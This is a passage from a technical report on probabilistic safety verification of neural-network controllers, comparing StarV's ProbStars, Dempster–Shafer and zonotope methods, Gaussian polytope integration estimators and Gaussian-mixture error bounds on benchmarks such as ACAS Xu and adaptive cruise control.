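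With n polytopes, the formula has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is more than a million for n = 20. StarV therefore also has an approximate mode that computes only lower and upper bounds. The largest P(Sᵢ) is a lower bound, and the sum of all the P(Sᵢ) is an upper bound.

For a convex safe set, one can avoid the overlaps by computing the probability of staying safe and subtracting it from one. Staying between −0.5 and 0.5 at every step is a conjunction of linear inequalities, so each sequence of signs yields one polytope. These polytopes overlap only on faces, and their probabilities add up to the probability of safety. The integrals must be accurate to well below one part in a million for the remainder to be meaningful.

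### StarV on a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and the 45 neural networks built for it are a standard test of verification tools. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible manoeuvres. Tran and colleagues put a Gaussian distribution on the inputs and compute the probability that a network violates a given property.

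For network 1-6 and property 2, the full calculation produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 contained violations. The total probability of these violations was 9.07 × 10⁻⁶. This figure covers only the truncated input region, a five-dimensional box that extends three standard deviations from the mean in each dimension and holds 0.9866 of the Gaussian mass. Nothing is proved about inputs outside the box, so the violation probability over all inputs is at most 0.0134, and nearly all of that bound is the probability of inputs outside the box.

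Filtering at 10⁻⁵ cut the number of output sets to 4,874 and the time from 1,287 to 228 seconds. But it replaced the single value with an interval from 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538, whose upper end is about 14,000 times the lower one.

As a check, Tran and colleagues also drew ten million samples. They report a violation probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 4 violations. If the true probability were 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, about 91 would be expected, and seeing as few as 4 would be practically impossible. They don't explain the gap, and say only that sampling needs many samples when violations are rare. Even if all the samples came from inside the truncated region, the expected number would rise only from 91 to 92.

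Two other figures are hard to reconcile with the description of the calculation as exact. In *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, Goubault and Putot (2024) quote the 2023 result for the same network and property as 1.87 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the 2025 value. For network 1-7 and property 3, the StarV paper reports an unfiltered value of 0.98657, which lies above the filtered interval of 0.98497 to 0.98531. The interval should contain that value because its upper limit counts every dropped set as unsafe.

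Numerical integration is one possible cause of these discrepancies. The 80,621 violating sets have an average probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and the total depends on estimating all of them well. Splitting into sets is exact in theory, but until someone resolves the discrepancies, the probabilities are better treated as estimates than as sound bounds.

### Adaptive cruise control

The closed-loop experiment in the StarV paper uses an adaptive cruise control benchmark, in which a network keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Tran and colleagues compare StarV with NeuroSymbolic, an earlier method that converts the temporal requirement into a large network and analyses that network.

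| Steps | Probability that the requirement holds | StarV time | NeuroSymbolic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 13.5 s |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 137.2 s |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 356.7 s |

StarV was 8 to 15 times faster than NeuroSymbolic. The probability it computed stayed at 0.9512 over 50 steps, and NeuroSymbolic's results suggest why. NeuroSymbolic computes a margin by which the requirement holds, and this margin was positive at every horizon, so every run it covered met the requirement. If both tools used the same initial states, 0.9512 is the Gaussian mass of the initial set, and the missing 0.0488 is tail mass lost to truncation. (A four-dimensional Gaussian cut off at 2.5 standard deviations on each axis has this mass.) In that case, the experiment shows that StarV is fast but doesn't test how well it measures a small failure probability.

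Tran's slides from February 2025 contain a harder case. The formula there is true if the distance to the car ahead becomes unsafe at some step up to T and stays unsafe for the next five steps. A distance is unsafe if it is at most 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. The probability is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, between 0.01902 and 0.01907 for T = 20, and between 0.0121 and 0.0125 for T = 30. The last two results contradict each other if the set-up is otherwise the same. Any run that meets the condition for T = 20 also meets it for T = 30, so the probability cannot fall. The slides do not explain the drop.

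### Dempster–Shafer structures

A ProbStar requires an exactly specified Gaussian, and small failure probabilities are very sensitive to its parameters. If the noise in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.1, the probability of ending above 0.5 at step 2 would rise from 3.9 to about 24 in a million. Goubault and Putot therefore begin with a probability box, a pair of lower and upper bounds on the cumulative distribution function. A probability box can describe a Gaussian whose mean is known only to lie between 0 and 1, for example.

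They turn the box into a Dempster–Shafer structure, a list of intervals with a weight for each. The weight is the probability that belongs to the interval, with no statement about where inside the interval it lies. For any event S this gives two limits:

total weight of intervals inside S ≤ P(S) ≤ total weight of intervals that meet S.

Passing an interval through a ReLU only changes its endpoints, but affine layers are harder to handle because separate intervals for each neuron lose the relations between neurons. Goubault and Putot address this by dividing the input region into boxes and propagating each box through the network as a zonotope (a probabilistic zonotope without its Gaussian part). On a toy network with 100 intervals per input, plain intervals bound one probability between 0.05 and 0.52, while zonotopes bound it between 0.25 and 0.26.

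To apply the same idea to two steps of the running example, we can cut each of the two disturbances into pieces one standard deviation wide and count a box as a possible failure if any point in it leads above 0.5. The probability of ending above 0.5 then lies between 0.9 and 47 in a million. Halving the width of the pieces narrows this range to between 1.6 and 13 in a million. These bounds are much looser than the ProbStar value of 3.9 in a million, and the computation grows faster. With 12 pieces per disturbance, the number of boxes multiplies by 12 at every step, while the number of ProbStars only doubles. However, the bounds require only the probability of each piece, or an interval containing it.

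On network 1-6, Goubault and Putot used 600,000 input boxes.

| Method | Probability of violating property 2 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ProbStars, all sets (Tran and colleagues) | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 s |
| ProbStars, filtered at 10⁻⁵ (Tran and colleagues) | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 | 228 s |
| Ten million samples (Tran and colleagues) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 223 s |
| Boxes and zonotopes (Goubault and Putot) | 0 to 0.0200 | 46 s |

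The times come from different computers. The box method has a tighter upper limit than filtered ProbStars here, and it is the only one of the four methods presented as fully guaranteed, but it can't distinguish a violation probability of one in a hundred thousand from zero. For network 3-1 its range is wider, at 0.0165 to 0.0879 against 0.0305 to 0.0726 for the filtered ProbStars of 2023. Goubault and Putot also chose the number of pieces for each input by hand. An automatic refinement took 112 seconds on network 1-6 and reached an upper limit of 0.0276.

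Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, choose the boxes adaptively. Their algorithm applies bound propagation to each box. If the bounds prove that the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the algorithm adds its probability to the corresponding total. Otherwise, it splits the box. The limits on the violation probability are valid whenever the user stops the algorithm, and under mild conditions they converge to the true value. The input region may be unbounded, so the method doesn't need to truncate a Gaussian first. On robustness questions about ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while an older tool took 33 minutes.

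The zonotope method assumes that the inputs are independent, but the components of a state in a control loop seldom are. In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda drop this assumption by using a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. On the toy network with uniform inputs and 1,000 intervals each, adding the copula narrows the plain-interval result from 0.062–0.502 to 0.248–0.252, nearly as tight as zonotopes. The method also handles sigmoid activations, and they apply it to networks that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. It does less well with Gaussian inputs and few intervals. With ten intervals per input, the limits are 0 and 0.98, compared with 0 and 0.1 for zonotopes. The intervals also lose more precision as networks get deeper.

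That work requires the copula to be known exactly. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) allows both the weights of the intervals and the dependence between inputs to be uncertain within limits. Its bounds hold for every distribution consistent with the user's specification. The computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the method has not yet been implemented. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, instead propagate the probability boxes by sampling, aiming to reduce the conservatism of the 2024 method.

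## The probability of a polytope under a Gaussian

A ProbStar calculation ends with a sum of integrals, one for each polytope of latent variables that leads to an unsafe state. Each integral has the form

P(Az ≤ b) = ∫ (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−|z|²/2) dz, taken over all z with Az ≤ b,

where z is a vector of n independent standard Gaussian variables. With a single inequality this is easy, because the projection of z onto any direction is again Gaussian. The half-space c·z ≥ t has probability Φ(−t/|c|), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

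Two inequalities are already harder. In the running example (whose figures are again original calculations), the larger of the two polytopes above 0.5 at step 2 is z₁ ≥ 0 and 0.5z₁ + z₂ ≥ 5, with the disturbances measured in standard deviations. Its probability is

∫ φ(z₁) Φ(0.5z₁ − 5) dz₁, for z₁ from 0 to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. Φ alone cannot express this integral. A computer can still evaluate it to many digits, which gives the 3.83 in a million found earlier, but each further variable adds another nested integral. For whole networks, Boetius and colleagues note that computing such probabilities is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

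### Whitening and the box formula

Whitening turns correlated Gaussian variables into independent standard ones. If x has mean μ and covariance Σ = CCᵀ, the whitened variable is z = C⁻¹(x − μ). The polytope Ax ≤ b becomes ACz ≤ b − Aμ, which is also a polytope.

If the whitened region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, from lᵢ to uᵢ in coordinate i, its probability is a product:

P = [Φ(u₁) − Φ(l₁)] · [Φ(u₂) − Φ(l₂)] · … · [Φ(uₙ) − Φ(lₙ)].

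This takes 2n evaluations of Φ, however small the probability is. Methods based on Gaussian mixtures or interval Markov chains use the same formula for the cells of a grid. A box in the original correlated variables usually becomes slanted after whitening, and the formula then no longer applies. However, the factor C is not unique, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so the formula works for a box in any orientation in the whitened coordinates.

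### Genz's separation of variables

The usual tool for a general polytope is an estimator that Alan Genz published in 1992. Botev reports in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016) that Genz's estimator is the default in Fortran, Matlab and R.

The algorithm first rotates the variables so that the first constraint involves only z₁, the second only z₁ and z₂, and so on. The limits on z₁ are then fixed numbers. The algorithm records the Gaussian mass e₁ between them and draws z₁ from the Gaussian restricted to that interval. Given z₁, the second constraint sets limits on z₂, so the algorithm records the mass e₂ between those limits, draws z₂, and continues in the same way up to zₙ. Every point drawn this way lies inside the polytope. The product e₁e₂…eₙ is an unbiased estimate of the polytope's probability, and the algorithm averages it over many draws.

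In the running example, e₁ is 0.5 and e₂ is Φ(0.5z₁ − 5). A relative standard error of 1 per cent requires nearly 200,000 random draws, compared with 2.6 billion for plain simulation. Many draws are still needed because half of them give an estimate below 0.8 in a million, while rare draws with a large z₁ raise the average.

Taking the constraints in the other order reduces the relative standard deviation of a single draw to about 0.2 per cent. The first factor is then the probability of the half-space, 3.87 in a million, and the second always lies between 0.987 and 1. Finding the best order is intractable in general, so implementations use a heuristic.

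They also replace random numbers with quasi-random points, which cover the space more evenly. Botev uses a standard method that builds the points from multiples of the square roots of primes, repeats the calculation with 12 random shifts, and estimates the error from the spread of the 12 averages. With N points, the error falls roughly like (log N)ⁿ/N, rather than like 1/√N as it does with random numbers.

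That error estimate is not a sound bound. Botev warns that the observed variance can be very small when the true variance is huge. In the running example, with the constraints in their original order and only 20 random draws, there is a 39 per cent chance that no draw has z₁ above 2. In that case the estimate averages 1.8 in a million, with an apparent standard error of about 0.6 in a million, although the true value is 3.83 in a million.

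### Botev's minimax tilting

Botev's method keeps the same sequence of draws but shifts the mean of each Gaussian towards the part of the polytope that contributes most to the probability, and multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the shift. Minimax tilting chooses the shifts that minimize M, the largest value the weighted result can take over the polytope. This problem has a unique solution, which a convex solver can find.

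With the constraints in their original order, the method shifts z₁ by 2.08, and the relative standard deviation of one draw falls from 440 to about 12 per cent. M is 4.23 in a million. The weighted results average to the true probability and none exceeds M, so M is also an upper bound on that probability. The bound is sound if one allows for rounding and solver error. Botev also gives a lower bound by fitting independent truncated Gaussians inside the polytope.

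An upper limit on each draw also allows an honest confidence interval. By Hoeffding's inequality, N independent draws give an interval of half-width ε with confidence 1 − α if

N ≥ log(2/α) · M²/(2ε²).

In the running example, estimating the probability to within 1 per cent of its true value with 95 per cent confidence takes about 22,000 draws. Reducing the chance of a larger error from 5 per cent to one in a billion takes only six times as many. Boetius and colleagues would still call the result "probably sound" rather than sound.

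Tilting's advantage over Genz's estimator is larger when the probability is small. Botev compares the two on negatively correlated variables, integrating over the cube from 0.5 to 1 in every coordinate. In 20 dimensions the probability is 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸, and the estimated relative errors are 37 per cent for Genz's method and 0.03 per cent for tilting. Above 25 dimensions Genz's method gives no meaningful answer, while tilting still has an estimated error of 0.06 per cent in 50 dimensions, where the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵³. The difference is modest for a larger region in 100 dimensions, with every coordinate above −0.5. Over 100 random correlation matrices, the median errors there are 1.0 per cent for Genz's method and 0.17 per cent for tilting.

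Tran's slides define the probability of a ProbStar using Botev's formula and the phrase "multivariate law under linear restrictions", which is nearly Botev's title. This suggests that StarV uses minimax tilting, but the paper by Tran and colleagues does not name an estimator. Botev's version allows at most as many two-sided constraints as variables. A ProbStar from an ACAS Xu network usually has more, since the input box already supplies five constraints on five variables before the first neuron splits the set. Leaving out the extra constraints enlarges the polytope, so an upper bound on the probability remains valid but a lower bound does not.

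### Bounds from half-spaces and boxes

A polytope lies inside each of its half-spaces, so the smallest half-space probability is an upper bound. The bound may also use any combination of the constraints with non-negative weights. The best choice is the half-space that touches the polytope at its nearest point to the origin, and if that distance is d, then

P ≤ Φ(−d).

In the running example, the nearest point is (2, 4), so d = √20 = 4.47 and the bound is 3.87 in a million, 1 per cent above the true value. If a solver returns inaccurate weights, the bound is looser but still valid.

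The union bound gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying every constraint, equal to one minus the sum of the probabilities of violating each. It is useful for a polytope that holds nearly all the probability mass, such as the set of noise sequences that keep the loop safe. For a polytope far out in the tail, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

Boxes inside a tail polytope give a better lower bound. The unbounded box z₁ ≥ 1.8, z₂ ≥ 4.1 lies inside the example's polytope, and the box formula gives its probability as 0.74 in a million. Using two boxes instead, 1.4 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2.2 with z₂ ≥ 4.3 and z₁ ≥ 2.2 with z₂ ≥ 3.9, raises the bound to 1.24 in a million. Getting within 1 per cent of the true value takes several hundred boxes, because boxes with sides parallel to the axes fit a slanted edge badly.

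Rotating the box solves the problem here. Let u be the coordinate in the direction of the nearest point and v the coordinate along the slanted edge. The box u ≥ 4.47, v ≥ −2.24 lies inside the polytope, and its probability is 3.82 in a million. This is a lower bound, and the half-space gives an upper bound of 3.87 in a million. A polytope with many edges near its closest point would need more boxes.

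*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses whitened boxes to avoid integrating over polytopes. The method divides the network's input space into boxes, called probabilistic hulls, and adds up the probabilities of those proved safe or unsafe, as in Boetius and colleagues' method. To find large boxes, it samples inputs near the safety boundary and fits a regression tree, whose leaves are the new boxes. It then repeats this on the undecided box with the highest probability. Li and colleagues report up to a tenfold speed-up over basic branch and bound. Unlike ProbStars, their method isn't limited to piecewise linear activations.

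The search starts from a bounded region that holds, for example, more than 99.999 per cent of the probability mass. The bounds remain sound because the mass outside counts as undecided. However, the search can never resolve that outside mass, which may be up to 10 in a million, so rare failures require a larger starting region.

### Dynamic programming and moments

Jones and Peet (2018), in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Evaluating Multivariate Gaussian Probabilities*, guarantee an error limit before the calculation begins. They write Az as a running sum that starts at zero and, at each step, adds one column of A multiplied by a standard Gaussian variable. The polytope's probability is the chance that the final sum is at most b in every component. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, computing this chance at each point of a grid with a one-dimensional integral per step. The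 grid has one dimension for each constraint, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of constraints.

The error bound accounts for the grid spacing, the probability mass beyond the edge of the grid, and the smoothing of the jump at the polytope's boundary. In Jones and Peet's simplest test, where the true value is 0.5, the bound is 28/√N + 4/√(N log N) for a grid spacing of 1/N. Reducing it below one in a million would require an N of about 8 × 10¹⁴. The method is therefore of little use for rare failures, and Jones and Peet acknowledge that it requires substantial computation.

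Semidefinite programming is another approach, and *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) lists it among the existing ways to compute reach probabilities. A moment bound uses a polynomial q that is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on the polytope. The probability is then at most the average of q under the Gaussian, which can be computed from the Gaussian's known moments. A semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, searches for the polynomial with the smallest average.

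Low-degree polynomials cannot match how quickly a Gaussian tail falls. In the running example, the best bound that uses only the mean and variance of 0.5z₁ + z₂ is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The best bound from a single power of that sum is 64 in a million, at degree 20. An optimised polynomial of degree 20 can give a tighter bound, but with ten variables the standard formulation requires a matrix with 184,756 rows.

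| Method | Bound for the running example, in a million (true value 3.83) |
|---|---|
| Half-space at the nearest point | at most 3.87 |
| Minimax tilting, largest weighted result | at most 4.23 |
| Moments, single power of degree 20 | at most 64 |
| Mean and variance only | at most 47,600 |
| One box on the original axes | at least 0.74 |
| Two boxes on the original axes | at least 1.24 |
| One turned box | at least 3.82 |

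### Cost in many dimensions

The number of boxes grows exponentially with dimension, so they cannot cover noise sequences over long horizons. Sampling scales far better. In another of Botev's tests, with 250 variables, tilting has an estimated error of 0.6 per cent with 10,000 samples. The sound bounds are much looser in that test, and the upper bound is about ten times the lower.

The R package *VeccTMVN*, available on R-universe, uses a Vecchia approximation, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. The computation for either estimator then grows linearly with the number of variables. The approximation also introduces an error that the spread between samples does not measure.

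### Errors over hundreds of thousands of sets

StarV's violation probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ for ACAS Xu network 1-6 is a sum over 80,621 polytopes. If each integral can be off by up to 10⁻⁸, the total can be off by up to 8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 90 times the reported value. Guaranteeing the total to within 10 per cent requires each integral to be accurate to about 10⁻¹¹.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of sets. With a standard error of 10⁻⁸ per set, the total would have a standard error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, almost a third of the reported value. But the errors may not be independent, because similar polytopes will tend to have similar errors if the program reuses the same quasi-random points for every set.

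An average upward error of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per set would explain the gap between StarV's result and the simulation, but nothing published shows that such an error occurred. The box formula offers a partial check, because the probabilities of all the output sets must add up to that of the input box, 0.9866. For network 1-7, all 500 sets violate the property, and their reported total matches that value to six digits. The check cannot detect an error of a few in a million in the small sets that decide the result for network 1-6.

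If the relative error in each polytope's probability is at most 5 per cent, so is the relative error in their sum, however many polytopes there are. Adding up sound lower and upper bounds for the separate polytopes also gives sound bounds on the total. In Botev's five-dimensional test, where the probability is 2.45 × 10⁻⁶, his method's lower and upper bounds differ by only about 1 per cent.

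## Gaussian mixtures with proved error bounds

In the running example, the number of ProbStars doubles at every step because the calculation tracks the distribution exactly. Approximating the distribution with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions, limits the number of pieces. The difficulty is then to prove a bound on how far the mixture can be from the true distribution after many steps.

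### Building the mixture

In their 2024 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues divide the state space into cells and choose a representative point in each one, normally its centre. Given a mixture P̂ₖ that approximates the state at step k, the next mixture takes three operations:

- Compute the probability ωᵢ that P̂ₖ gives to each cell i.
- Apply the closed-loop map to the cell's representative point cᵢ.
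- Place a copy of the noise Gaussian at g(cᵢ), with weight ωᵢ.

The sum of these weighted Gaussians is P̂ₖ₊₁. The approximation moves every state in a cell as if it were at the cell's representative point, so a neural controller only has to be evaluated at those points. If the cells are boxes aligned with the noise, the box formula gives the weights. Each component contributes to each cell, so the computation grows with the square of the mixture's size.

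In the running example (figures are again original calculations), the state after one step from 0 is exactly Gaussian. With cells of width 0.1, the cell from 0 to 0.1 has probability 0.341 and representative point 0.05, so the step-2 mixture has a component with weight 0.341 and mean 0.025. The cell from −0.1 to 0 has the same weight, but its component has mean −0.015. The whole mixture gives a failure probability of 5.5 in a million at step 2, compared with the true value of 4.7 in a million.

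### The total variation bound

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the TV between the mixture and the true distribution is at most 0.01, the mixture's failure probability is within 0.01 of the true one, whatever the shape of the unsafe set.

To bound it, let Q be the distribution obtained by passing P̂ₖ through the exact transition kernel. By the triangle inequality,

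TV(Pₖ₊₁, P̂ₖ₊₁) ≤ TV(Pₖ₊₁, Q) + TV(Q, P̂ₖ₊₁).

The first term is the error carried over from earlier steps. Pₖ₊₁ and Q result from applying the same kernel to Pₖ and P̂ₖ. Applying the same kernel to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so this term is at most TV(Pₖ, P̂ₖ).

The second term is the new error. For a state x in cell i, Q uses a Gaussian centred at g(x), while the mixture uses one centred at g(cᵢ). Two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart have a total variation distance of erf(d/(2√2σ)). Taking the worst state in each cell gives

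TV(Pₖ₊₁, P̂ₖ₊₁) ≤ TV(Pₖ, P̂ₖ) + Σ ωᵢ erf(dᵢ/(2√2σ)),

where dᵢ is the largest value of |g(x) − g(cᵢ)| over cell i. In several dimensions, the same formula holds with the distance measured in standard deviations of the noise.

For a neural controller, bound propagation can bound dᵢ. If it gives lower and upper bounds l and h for g on the cell, then dᵢ is at most the larger of h − g(cᵢ) and g(cᵢ) − l. On the cell from 0 to 0.1, the exact range of g is 0 to 0.05, so dᵢ is 0.025 and the cell's error term, before weighting, is 0.10. Bounding the plant and network separately with intervals gives a range of −0.07 to 0.12, which raises the term to 0.37. In this example, the looseness shrinks in proportion to the cell width, so cells about a quarter as wide bring the term back to about 0.10.

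A grid cannot cover an unbounded state space, so Figueiredo and colleagues grid a box that contains nearly all of the mixture's probability and treat everything outside it as one more region. Total variation never exceeds 1, so this region adds at most its own probability to the error. In the running example, the probability that the state lies outside the safe set at step 1 is 0.57 in a million. By comparison, truncating the noise at ±0.25 adds 12,400 in a million to the error bound at every step.

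The cells inside the box contribute much more to the error bound than the tails do. With cells of width 0.1, each cell's unweighted error is 0.10 for positive states and 0.06 for negative ones, so the bound at step 2 is 0.080. Cells of width 0.01 reduce these figures to 0.010, 0.006 and 0.008.

The true total variation error at step 2 with the wider cells is about 0.003. The bound is more than twenty times larger because it uses the worst-case error in each cell and adds up errors that mostly cancel. States to the right of a cell's centre move too little to the right, and states to its left move too little to the left. Because of this cancellation, the true error falls with the square of the cell width, while the bound falls only in proportion to the width.

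This is a serious weakness when failures are rare. At step 2, the mixture's estimate of the failure probability is 5.5 in a million, only 17 per cent above the true value. The certified bound adds an error term of 0.080 to that estimate, which makes the bound about 17,000 times the true value. Lowering the error term to 10 in a million would take about 80,000 cells across the safe set.

### Results on four benchmarks

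Figueiredo and colleagues start with cells that each hold about 1 per cent of the probability, then split those that contribute most to the bound. The table gives their results for one step of an unstable two-dimensional polynomial system.

| Noise variance | Components at first | Bound | Components after five refinements | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 0.020 | 31,070 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 124 | 0.061 | 59,660 | 0.003 |
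| 0.01 | 115 | 0.205 | 112,994 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 127 | 0.471 | 127,220 | 0.020 |

Less noise makes the bound worse, the opposite of its effect with truncation. Two narrow Gaussians with slightly different means hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them is close to its maximum of 1. The bound depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of the states, and here the initial spread is the same in every row. In the running example, halving the noise also halves the spread of the states, so the same number of cells, scaled to match, would give the same error.

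In two dimensions, splitting a cell in half along each axis produces four cells, and for small noise each round of refinement roughly halves the bound. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many components, and in d dimensions it would take about 2ᵈ times as many.

The errors accumulate over several steps. For a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and whose state is its position and heading, the bound rises from 0.028 at the first step to 0.198 at the fifth. An evenly spaced grid of the same size gives a bound of 0.99 at the first step. For the polynomial system, the bound rises from 0.004 to 0.099 in seven steps. The other two benchmarks are linear systems, and none of the four has a neural controller.

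The paper also certifies the probability that one of the linear systems is inside an obstacle at a given step. The comparison values come from 10,000 simulated runs.

| Step | Simulated probability | Certified upper bound | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 18.4% | 21.5% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 38.0% | 42.1% | 4.1 |
| 7 | 20.9% | 25.6% | 4.7 |
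| 8 | 3.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 6.2 |

These bounds are useful when the system is often in the obstacle. By step 10 it has passed the obstacle, and nearly all of the 6.2 per cent is accumulated approximation error.

### From single steps to whole paths

Each row of that table covers one step. A union bound over all ten steps gives 115 per cent, so the published figures give no useful bound on the path failure probability.

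The union bound counts the approximation error repeatedly. If each step adds at most e to the total variation error, the error at step k is at most ke, and the sum over T steps is

e + 2e + … + Te = eT(T + 1)/2.

It grows like T², even though each new approximation adds only e.

The following derivation, original to this report, restores linear growth by making unsafe states absorbing. It adds a state, F, for "failed". From a safe state, the loop moves as before, except that any result outside the safe set becomes F. Once in F, the loop stays there. The path failure probability over T steps is then the probability that the modified loop is in F at step T, which is a per-step probability.

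The total variation argument still works for the modified loop. A common random step cannot increase the distance between two distributions, whatever the kernel. Relabelling all unsafe outcomes as F can't increase the distance between two Gaussians either, so the erf formula remains a valid upper bound. F is a cell with only one state in it and adds no error. Hence

path failure probability ≤ P̂(F at step T) + Te.

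If the safe set is bounded, this version no longer needs the outer region, because every state outside the grid has already become F.

In the running example with cells of width 0.01, e is at most 0.01 and the first step is exact. Over ten steps, the accumulated error is at most 0.45 with the union bound and 0.09 with an absorbing state. The union bound becomes uninformative at 15 steps, and the absorbing-state bound does so just after 100. For ten steps, truncation gave 0.117 or 0.063, and set erosion gave 0.0017. Matching the set erosion figure would take more than 5,000 cells.

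### Wasserstein distance

Total variation ignores how far apart two states are, so point masses at 0.25 and 0.26 have the largest possible total variation distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The methods below mostly use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved.

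The basic operation is quantisation, which moves all the probability in each cell to its representative point. The average squared distance moved gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein error,

q = (Σ ∫ |x − cᵢ|² dP(x))^(1/2), with the i-th integral taken over cell i.

Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* that the bound is exact if every state moves to its nearest representative point. They quantise the noise as well as the state, so their approximation is a finite list of points. Total variation could not measure its error, because the total variation distance between a list of points and a continuous distribution is always 1.

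Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, keep the noise Gaussian and build a mixture in the same way as the 2024 method. Around it they place a ball of distributions that contains the true one. Let θₖ be the ball's radius at step k, and L the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. For known noise, the simplest form of the recursion is

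θₖ₊₁ = L(θₖ + q).

At each step, quantisation adds q to the radius, and the map multiplies the total by at most L. Adding the same independent noise to both distributions does not increase the distance between them. If L is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and the radius approaches Lq/(1 − L). The total variation bound instead carries earlier errors forward in full.

In the running example, L is 0.5 and q is about w/√12 for cells of width w. The radius therefore never exceeds about 0.029 for cells of width 0.1, or 0.0029 for cells of width 0.01, however long the system runs.

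The recursion also handles noise whose distribution is uncertain. If the distribution is known only to lie within Wasserstein distance θ_w of a given Gaussian, each step adds θ_w, and the limit rises by θ_w/(1 − L). Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.11 are exactly 0.01 apart, so allowing for both in the running example raises the limit by 0.02.

### Local slopes and compression

A single Lipschitz constant can be very pessimistic, because it describes the steepest part of the map even if the state almost never goes there. Both 2025 papers therefore use inequalities of the form

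|g(x) − g(cᵢ)|² ≤ αᵢ|x − cᵢ|² + βᵢ.

The radius depends on the largest αᵢ and the probability-weighted average of the βᵢ, so in a steep region with little probability, the algorithm can set αᵢ to zero and accept a large βᵢ. Bound propagation supplies the coefficients. Once the radius is above zero, the exact location of the probability is unknown, so the inequality has to hold for every x in the state space, not just in cell i.

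Figueiredo and colleagues compare the two kinds of bound after 50 steps with an estimate from 500,000 samples.

| System | Lipschitz constant only | Local coefficients | Estimate from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network layer, three dimensions | 0.356 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Mountain Car | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Four connected water tanks | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.077 |

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must drive back and forth to get out of a valley. Its local bound levels off because the car's motion is bounded. The tank system has linear dynamics, so its two bounds are equal. For all three systems, even the tighter bound is between 6 and 47 times the estimated distance.

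In 2024, Figueiredo and colleagues left compression to future work. Compression reduces the number of components with a known loss of accuracy. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti do it by clustering the points g(cᵢ) before adding the noise. They use a linear program to compute the Wasserstein distance between the original points and the clusters, and include it in the radius as the compression error. The printed algorithm adds this error before multiplying by the slope, although the clustering happens after the map is applied. For a contracting loop, this understates the radius. A sound version would add the full error after the multiplication.

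Choosing better points at the outset also saves components. *discretize_distributions* (Adams, Alwash and Laurenti, 2025) presents a Python package that quantises Gaussian mixtures and returns a certified Wasserstein error. It groups components around the peaks of the mixture and places one grid of points per peak where the covariances allow it. On a mixture of three Gaussians, this gives an error of 0.47 with 19 points, while a separate grid for each component gives 0.46 with 29 points. For a two-peaked mixture in two dimensions, the error falls from 0.467 with 10 points to 0.020 with 10,000, and either calculation takes less than a second.

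### A neural model of a pendulum

One of the benchmarks used by Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti is a network with two hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, trained to imitate the motion of a pendulum. This network models the plant and is not a controller.

After 20 steps, the radius is 0.554 with 10 quantisation points and compression to a single Gaussian, and 0.355 with 1,000 points and ten components. The radius grows slowly throughout the run, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of bounding the slope of a network tightly. In tests with 100 points, raising the uncertainty about the noise, θ_w, from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the final radius from 0.42 to 2.49.

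The paper uses these radii to locate the mean of the true distribution, which must lie within θₖ of the mixture's mean. For another benchmark, it concludes that the system avoids the obstacles "in expectation". This is much weaker than a bound on the probability of a collision, since a vehicle that passes an obstacle equally often on the left and on the right may have its mean position inside the obstacle.

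### From a radius to a failure probability

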